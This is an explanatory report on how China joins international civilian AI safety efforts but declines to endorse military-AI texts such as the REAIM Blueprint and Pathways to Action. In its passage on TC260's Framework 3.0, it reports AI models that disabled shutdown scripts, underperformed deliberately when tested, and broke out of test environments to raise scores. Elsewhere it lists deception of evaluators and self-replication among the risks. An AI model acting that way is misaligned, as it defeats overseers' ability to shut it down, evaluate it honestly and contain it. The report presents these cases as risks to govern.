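# China's openness on civilian AI safety and its caution on military AI

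## Civilian and military AI as separate subjects of diplomacy

Since 2023 the Chinese government has joined many international efforts on the safety of civilian artificial intelligence (AI), but it has declined to endorse the texts of the 2024 and 2026 international summits on AI in the armed forces. On 9 September 2024 a Chinese standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework, a national guidance document on the risks of AI, at a cybersecurity event in Guangzhou, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The next day, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a text on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, at the Seoul summit of REAIM, an intergovernmental series that began in The Hague in 2023, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain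 (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). A Chinese delegation attended the ministers' session that day, but China chose not to support the text, according to the Korea Herald's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024, on the portal Daum).

China publishes rules for civilian AI and seeks partners for them, yet it did not endorse the Blueprint, a fairly mild text about military AI. The events of those two days in September cannot by themselves explain the difference. A Chinese committee wrote the Framework for Chinese companies, while the Blueprint came out of a summit hosted by other countries. About 30 of the governments present, including India and Israel, also did not endorse the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). But the pattern has lasted for years, and it rests on a division between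 civilian and military AI that China did not invent.

### How governments divided the subject

Diplomats were treating AI in weapons as a separate subject well before the current wave of concern about AI. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over that work in 2017. Other AI issues went to bodies that deal with trade, technology, development or human rights.

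The United Nations General Assembly put the division between civilian and military AI in writing in 2024. On 21 March it adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, with the United States, Japan and Britain among the sponsors. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), limited that phrase to systems "in the non-military domain". That summer China introduced its own resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which also excluded military applications, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The resolution that created them, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), states that both are "limited to the non-military domain".

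The UN General Assembly took up military AI later than civilian AI. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office, dates the Assembly's first consideration of the subject to the session that opened in September 2024. Until then, smaller groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), followed on 24 December 2024. In it, member states describe responsible military AI as "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy". Four of those five adjectives also appear in the March definition, which expressly excludes the armed forces. The military resolution passed through the First Committee, where disarmament diplomats sit, while the civilian one went to the Assembly under an agenda item on economic and social development.

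*Civilian AI safety* means work to prevent harm from AI that people develop and use outside the armed forces. It covers misuse by criminals or terrorists, the possibility that people lose control of a very capable system, and more ordinary failures such as discrimination and leaks of personal data. *Military AI* means AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The military subject is itself divided, since the UN Secretary-General's report on it, which the December resolution requested, concentrates on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. UNODA counts counter-piracy and border security among its examples of "military and security" uses, though in many countries coastguards and police do that work.

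Dividing AI by user works tolerably for diplomats but suits the technology badly, because civilians and armies can use the same model. A freight firm can use a general-purpose language model, of the kind companies sell by subscription, to read road reports, plan routes for a few hundred lorries and rewrite the schedule when a bridge closes. An army staff can use the same model to do this for lorries carrying fuel and ammunition, and then to draft several ways of crossing the river under fire. The General Assembly's civilian resolution covers the firm's use, and its military resolution covers the army's. A fault that leads the model to invent a bridge is dangerous in both places, and a laboratory that fixes it improves the model for the army as well as the firm.

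AI accidents can also be hard to classify as civilian or military. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and, separately, to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials might have to choose which of the two to use before anyone knew who had launched the agent.

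### Who acts for China

Several Chinese bodies deal with foreigners on AI, and their powers differ widely. The Foreign Ministry represents the state abroad. Its Department of Arms Control handles disarmament, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and its diplomats can endorse a text in China's name. The Ministry of Science and Technology has represented China in civilian AI diplomacy, and sent Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

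The Commerce Ministry became involved more recently. In May 2026, the leaders of China and the United States agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The first exchange took place within trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York on 20 September, opposite the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesman described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Trade officials can negotiate over tariffs and chips, but they have no authority over military uses of AI.

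China's leading AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. Developers must file a model with it and meet its standards before they can legally launch the model in China, as Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, explained in 2025. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which the national Standardization Administration formed, wrote the Governance Framework and is close to the regulator. When TC260 released the Framework, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration praised it as one of the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024). The committee issued a fuller version on 15 September 2025, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes for European standards bodies.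 Neither the committee nor the regulator directs the armed forces, and the 2024 text applies mainly to the private sector, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

Chinese AI companies and research institutes attend conferences abroad, sign voluntary pledges and take part in unofficial talks, none of which bind any government. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety. Their independence is open to doubt. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that the companies build the technology while the state decides its purpose, and that Beijing therefore comes to negotiations with "a more unified state position" than Washington. She cites Manus, an AI company whose executives the authorities barred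 from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. Outsiders can learn something about a company's testing from its signature, and perhaps about what the regulators will tolerate, but nothing about the army's plans.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is separate from all of this. It answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that is also a state organ with the same leadership. Under China's constitution, the Commission directs the armed forces and its chairman has overall responsibility for its work. The Ministry of National Defense handles the PLA's contacts with foreign militaries but commands no troops. Xi Jinping chairs the Commission, leads the Party and is president, so the civilian ministries and the PLA report separately, but both ultimately to him.

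Only the Central Military Commission, and in practice Xi, can commit the armed forces to a limit on how they use AI. A treaty that China ratified would bind the whole state, including the PLA, but the REAIM texts are not treaties. The Foreign Ministry could have endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul on China's behalf, but any change in the PLA's practice would have depended on orders from the Commission. For the same reason, a statement by Xi about human control over AI deserves closer attention than the same statement by a ministry spokesman.

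### Anquan, endorsement and readouts

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and harm to people, and security concerns enemies and the protection of the state, so translations vary. Xinhua's English report of 9 September 2024 describes the committee's framework as one for AI "security governance", while the committee's own English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (TC260, 2024). For their pledge that December, the companies used both words, "AI safety and security".

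Chinese regulators define AI safety broadly. Colville examined standards released by the Cyberspace Administration in March 2025, which require developers to guard against 31 main risks and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month. Some of the risks would be familiar in any country, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity". Wang likewise considers regime security part of what Beijing means by AI safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace holds that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns such as existential risk, though Colville disputes this. Both readings can be right, since the term is broad enough to cover both censorship and runaway AI. Readers therefore cannot assume that "AI safety" in an English translation means what a researcher in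 London or San Francisco would mean by it. The Chinese word translated as "safety" is also part of the term for "national security", so official texts can use the same word for protecting users and protecting the state.

Most international texts on AI are non-binding. Governments state what they intend or consider right, but no courts, inspectors or penalties enforce these statements. The texts can still shape later law and give critics something to quote. The title of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates the force of the Blueprint, which AFP itself reported is not legally binding. The Blueprint's supporters called for "human control and involvement" in decisions on nuclear weapons but could not impose a ban.

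*Endorsement* means that a government lets the hosts list it among a text's supporters. Newspapers often write "signed", but there is no treaty to ratify or leave. Endorsement is a stronger signal than attendance, or than silence when the General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, which means only that no member asked for one. A refusal to endorse is harder to interpret, because a government may dislike a clause, the hosts or the whole forum. China endorsed the "modest" call to action at The Hague in 2023 but not the "more action-oriented" Blueprint that followed (both descriptions are from Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*).

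A *readout* is a government's own summary of a meeting. Each government stresses what suits it and leaves out what does not, so a point that appears in only one account may be an agreement, a hope or a misunderstanding. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a commitment that would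 apply to the PLA.

### Main events, 2023–2026

| Date | Subject | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military | China endorses the call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague |
| October 2023 | Civilian | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 1 November 2023 | Civilian | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI |
| 14 May 2024 | General | Chinese and US officials hold talks on AI in Geneva |
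| 1 July 2024 | Civilian | The UN General Assembly adopts China's resolution on AI capacity-building |
| 9 September 2024 | Civilian | TC260 releases the Governance Framework |
| 10 September 2024 | Military | 61 states, without China, endorse the Blueprint for Action in Seoul |
| 16 November 2024 | Military | Xi and President Joe Biden affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
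| 24 December 2024 | Military | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI |
| 26 July 2025 | Civilian | China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai |
| 15 September 2025 | Civilian | TC260 releases version 2.0 of the Governance Framework |
| February 2026 | Military | China and the US both decline to endorse Pathways to Action, the text of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña |
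| May 2026 | General | Xi and Trump agree in Beijing to launch an AI dialogue |
| 26 September 2026 | General | China and the US announce the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Scope disputed | Xi and Trump discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen |

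## China's part in civilian AI safety efforts since 2023

In October 2023, about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the Initiative, the Foreign Ministry encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Both passages appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, chose the statements in the memo to show that Beijing wants to cooperate. One sentence of the Initiative urges all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military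 AI. Chinese diplomats were thus willing to mention military AI in a general text of their own, where the sentence set no limit on any country and the Initiative was not binding.

The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi produced seven main texts on civilian AI. None is binding, and the Chinese government signed three of them.

| Text | Date | What the signatories undertake | Who signed from China |
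|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Study the risks of advanced AI together and write national policies on them | The government |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Bring governments and developers together on testing | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Cooperate on AI governance | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024, with more signers on 7 February 2025 | Publish company safety frameworks with limits on risk | Zhipu, then MiniMax and 01.AI |
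| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Nobody |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | The government |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Widen access to AI and its benefits | The government |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain convened the Bletchley summit to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among the 28 countries that took part alongside the European Union. The signatories accepted that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by not acting as people intend. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding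 of the risks and to write domestic policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They set no deadlines or penalties. The Declaration mentions uses of AI from housing to justice but not armed forces, so a government could sign it without any consequence for its military.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not the Chinese government or any Chinese company. The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul the following May, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

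The wider group of ministers who met in Seoul on 22 May 2024 went further than Bletchley by agreeing to develop shared thresholds, in time for the next summit in France, for deciding when a model's abilities pose severe risks. Their examples included a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the discussions, but China is not on its list of signatories. The British notes give no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing, though Ireland is a member of the European Union, which signed.

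Less than four months later, also in Seoul, China did not endorse the REAIM Blueprint for Action on military AI. In both civilian AI safety and military AI, it had joined a general text but not a more specific one that followed. China may therefore leave an AI text unsigned for reasons unrelated to the armed forces.

### How Chinese companies have kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and the only Chinese one was Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit in early 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks, at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that point. Each also promised not to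 develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

Britain extended the list on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that the additions were two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Three of the twenty companies on the list were then Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei did not join, although all three had signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024.

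None of the three Chinese signers had published a framework by December 2025. METR, an American organisation that evaluates advanced models, keeps a public list of which signers have issued a document about evaluating and managing severe risks, but it does not grade the contents. At that date METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 17 signers from other countries. Of the other five, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing.

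The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI developers on safety, reached a similar result by comparing each company's public documents with a set of governance measures. In November 2025 the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) recorded no public safety framework at three of the companies it graded. The institute's index that winter covered eight developers, including three from China (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba). The other five, which were American and British, all had frameworks on METR's list.

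These counts measure publication, not testing. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities without publishing the results, and Chinese regulators already require developers to test for many other risks before launch. But in Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks, partly so that outsiders could see at what point a company would stop. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell what result would lead Zhipu to withhold a model.

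### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese government has written much more about frontier risk in documents for its own industry than in the international agreements it has signed. The main domestic document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the standards committee close to the Cyberspace Administration. The committee wrote the first version in 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and has revised it every September since. The framework is non-binding guidance.

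In the first version, TC260 sorted risks into two classes. *Inherent* risks come from the technology: models whose reasoning nobody can trace, biased or invented output, poisoned training data, and back doors in software. *Application* risks come from how people use AI, and the committee divided them into risks in cyberspace, risks in the real world, risks to people's thinking and ethical risks. The real-world risks included AI helping non-experts who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The last ethical risk listed was loss of control, in which AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

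The committee's list of risks shows how much *anquan* can cover. Under supply chains, it includes export restrictions by "certain countries" that cut off chips and software. The committee treats American chip controls, which a reader in Washington would call a security policy, as a safety risk for China's AI industry.

TC260 paired each risk with technical remedies and with measures for governments, industry bodies and others. To prevent weapons misuse, for example, it said developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and should be able to trace who uses a system and for what. It also said the authorities should grade AI systems by risk and register those above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. For loss of control, the committee's table lists only emergency management for AI in key sectors, such as government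 departments and critical infrastructure, which would be of little use against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

#### The 2025 revision

In September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre issued Version 2.0, which added a third class, *derivative* risks. These are the wider effects of AI on society, such as lost jobs, pressure on electricity and water, and damage to education. The committee also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, a system's grade depends on where and how widely people use it, and on how intelligent it is.

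The revision treats loss of control more seriously, making its prevention a governing principle and adding an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix's first requirement is a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The committee also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It now explained how models could help terrorists with weapons. Models absorb relevant knowledge from broad training data, and tools that let them look up further documents can fill the gaps. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, consider the additions on control and the fuller treatment of weapons a significant change. They call the explanation "perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment" by the Chinese government that models absorb such dual-use knowledge in training.

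Some of what commentators credited to version 2.0 of the framework was already in the first version. The advice to exclude weapons data from training dates from 2024, as does the passage on self-replicating, self-aware AI that Jiang (2025) quoted from the new text in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. In version 2.0, the committee gave the risk more prominence and added a specific remedy. Its response to the misuse of open models, which anyone can download and alter, was weaker. It asked only for stronger assessment of the flaws that pass from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find that response unsatisfying and conclude that China still gives development more weight than risk.

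Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese writing has no established definition of the central term, loss of control (*shikong*), as applied to AI. It gives the term two senses. A system may stop working as its rules or users intend, or people may lose the ability to steer it. A circuit breaker helps in the first case only if people can still steer the system.

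#### Version 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee writes in the framework that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

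The Framework's 2026 text lists deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities among the inherent risks of models, and autonomous cyberattacks among the risks of their use. A new appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The committee also commits to studying agreed international rules on catastrophic AI risk. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the Framework as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory.

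#### What the Framework says about military use

The 2024 text does not cover how armed forces should use AI. Its closest passages are about terrorists and other outsiders who might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, AI-designed cyber weapons, and "cognitive warfare", by which the committee means fake news and social media bots that interfere in another country's affairs. It advises users in key areas, such as government departments, to keep AI under human authorisation and control, but does not name the military. Version 3.0 has chapters and appendices on industry, agents and general users, but none on armed forces.

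This silence is weak evidence about the PLA's intentions, because TC260 has no authority over the armed forces. But the Framework shows that Chinese experts, with government approval, regard human control of AI as a practical engineering requirement, so they could not easily call it meaningless if foreign diplomats proposed it for weapons.

### Paris, New Delhi and a Chinese organisation

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the focus of these meetings had moved from danger towards economic opportunity and access. Three weeks earlier, in a Davos speech that MIRI quotes, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had called reckless competition between countries on AI a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. China then signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not. The signatories agreed to narrow digital divides and to make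 AI open, transparent, safe and trustworthy, but they set no thresholds for dangerous abilities of the kind that ministers had promised in Seoul. China's signature is therefore better evidence of its interest in shared access and in diplomacy with developing countries than of any view on catastrophic risk.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 continued in that direction. It is voluntary and mostly about wider access to AI and its benefits. China endorsed it, and this time the United States and Britain did too. China has therefore never been alone in signing or declining a text at these summits, and the United States has signed some of the texts that China did not and declined one that China signed.

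China set out its own programme on 26 July 2025, when the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that day, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The Action Plan calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" and also covers infrastructure, data, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. Like the 2023 Initiative, it is a non-binding policy statement.

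The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai says China has carried out the plan through work in multilateral bodies, the supply of open-source models, training projects, digital infrastructure and industrial applications. All of these widen access to AI. The centre recommends that cooperation with poorer countries also include tools for assessing safety, but it presents the plan's main achievement as turning AI from a resource that a few countries hold into one that more can use.

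China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference. In July 2026, governments held a signing ceremony for its founding agreement and placed its headquarters in Shanghai. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the weekly bulletin of 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a Chinese research centre on the security of industrial control systems, reported the event. At the same conference the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued a cooperation plan with eight actions, including joint work on safety governance. TC260 has already told Chinese industry to expect a role for the new organisation, naming it in version 3.0 of the Framework as a platform for aligning rules and technical standards between countries.

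### Safety bodies, company pledges and binding rules

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes after Bletchley. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions. Its leaders include the policy scholar Xue Lan, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Yi Zeng, a scientist who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The network describes AI governance as vital to the future of humanity. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, which collected these remarks, treats them as signs of official interest. They show that people with access to the government take extreme risks seriously, but not that the government has adopted their view.

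CnAISDA's future is uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's main channel for international work on AI safety. That work would then move from a network of scientists to an intergovernmental body with a broader purpose.

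Some of the same scientists also meet foreign colleagues without an official mandate. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the most recent meeting, in April 2026, participants warned that non-state groups with limited skills might obtain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The meetings kept Chinese and foreign scientists in contact during the two years when the Chinese and American governments held no formal discussions of AI risk, before their leaders agreed on a dialogue in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

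Chinese companies have meanwhile made further promises at home. The AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, organised the 17-company pledge of December 2024. In July 2025 the academy's head, Yu Xiaohui, launched an expanded version with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report for the Chinese technology site ITHome, lists two additions: more international cooperation on safety governance, and prevention of frontier risks. The academy planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the domestic pledge therefore has a body in China to check on the companies, though a state institute may not publish what it finds.

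China has been slower to make binding rules on frontier AI risk than on other matters. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer identified control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser factors. By then, standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no limit on any model. Interim rules for services in which AI imitates human interaction took effect in mid-July 2026. These rules concern safety, since TC260 has warned that such products can make users emotionally dependent, but they do not address catastrophic risk.

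The closest China has come to a binding rule on loss of control is a standard for AI agents, still in preparation. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a project for a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agent applications, according to a later issue of the bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, which calls it the first of its kind in the world. Approval starts the drafting, and the standard will bind companies only once it is issued. On 31 July Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a general AI law that would balance development and safety.

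## China's part in multinational talks on military AI

China's arms control diplomats submitted papers on autonomous weapons years before the REAIM summits began. Outside the UN, China has endorsed only one of the four main texts on military AI since 2023. In the General Assembly, it has supported a broad resolution on military AI but abstained on narrower ones about autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

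### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch government hosted the first REAIM summit. China, the United States and dozens of other countries endorsed its closing text, the Call to Action, but 20 attending governments had not done so by the end, according to Courthouse News, an American news service.

The 25 points of REAIM's Call to Action (2023) are mostly statements of concern and invitations. The endorsers accepted that they could not fully foresee how AI would affect warfare. They noted that an army may fall behind its rivals if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before testing it enough. They committed to working to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions, and they stressed human oversight while allowing for people's limited time and capacities. They invited states to write national strategies and exchange good practice. The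 text does not mention nuclear weapons or name any system or practice that an army should give up.

Human rights experts and academics complained that the Call was not binding and did not address dangers such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. At the same summit, the only one whose text China endorsed, the United States proposed its own framework and China was already recommending work through the UN.

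### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. Ninety-six countries sent government representatives, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The 61 that endorsed the Blueprint included the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Pakistan and Ukraine, the Korea Herald reported on Daum.

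The Blueprint, reproduced in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points and is more specific than the Call. Its endorsers singled out five uses of AI: weapons, systems that help commanders make decisions in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. They listed an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. They agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that people must keep an appropriate role, including judgement and control over the use of force. They also agreed that military staff should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces.

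The nuclear passage drew the most attention in the press. The endorsers urged governments to keep AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction, and called it especially crucial to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this broader than a rule that a person must give the launch order. It could also cover software that analyses radar signals and advises a leader that missiles are coming. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed a narrower principle, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

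Most of the Blueprint would constrain an army little. The points that begin with "commit" concern continued discussion and help for countries with less expertise. The endorsers also stated that work on responsible use should not hamper research and development, and that states face different security conditions. But they encouraged legal reviews of new systems, confidence-building measures between states and exchanges of information on good practice. They also acknowledged other initiatives, including the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which China supports, and a US-led declaration, which China has not joined.

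Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that "we will never have the whole world on board". Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint an incremental step and warned that going too fast could put many countries off.

#### What the Chinese delegation said

Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). He urged all countries, especially the major powers, to be prudent, respect one another's security concerns, and avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments, staff training and different levels of management for different systems. Much of this matches the Blueprint, so China's refusal is hard to explain as a rejection of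 the document's general principles.

The day after the summit, a reporter from Dragon TV, a Shanghai broadcaster, noted that China had attended and asked for details. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the delegation had set out China's principles and that China would remain "open and constructive in working with other parties", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). She did not mention the Blueprint or explain why China did not endorse it, and the reporter had not asked her why. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping China's decision but gave no reason for it either.

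### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain's foreign and defence ministries held the third REAIM summit on 4 and 5 February 2026 (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026). At its close, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the Pathways to Action. Neither China nor the United States did, although the United States had endorsed both earlier texts.

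More governments joined later, and by July 2026 the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries, including nuclear-armed France, Britain and Pakistan. China, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were not on the list. About three-quarters of the governments at The Hague had endorsed the text by the end of the meeting, compared with just under two-thirds in Seoul and about two-fifths in A Coruña. China was part of a much larger group of non-endorsers in 2026 than in 2024, and that group now included its main rival, the United States.

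The 28 paragraphs of REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) are meant to turn the principles of the earlier summits into practice. The recommendations for national use include:

- a risk assessment before an army deploys a system, with regular updates as conditions change
- testing for defined uses, with certification where appropriate
- records that let investigators trace what a system did, and a way of reporting incidents
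- a named official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work.

Governments would also share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, and consider visiting one another's facilities and setting up ways to communicate in a crisis. These steps are voluntary, and those on information sharing and visits apply only where consistent with national security. The endorsers agreed that AI used for decision support should "support, not replace" human judgement, but the amount of human involvement would depend on circumstances such as the system's function, its benefits and the operators' fatigue.

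The nuclear passage from Seoul does not appear in the Pathways, so it cannot fully explain why China has refused to endorse REAIM texts since 2023, though it may have mattered in Seoul. The endorsers in A Coruña listed loss of control among the risks and warned that AI might improve faster than people's methods of checking it. They named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities. TC260 was by then telling Chinese developers to guard against loss of control in civilian systems, so Chinese officials were already familiar with this concern.

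### The American declaration

The framework the United States put forward at The Hague became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is also non-binding, but a single government launched it and gathered support for it, whereas a group of countries hosts the REAIM summits. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

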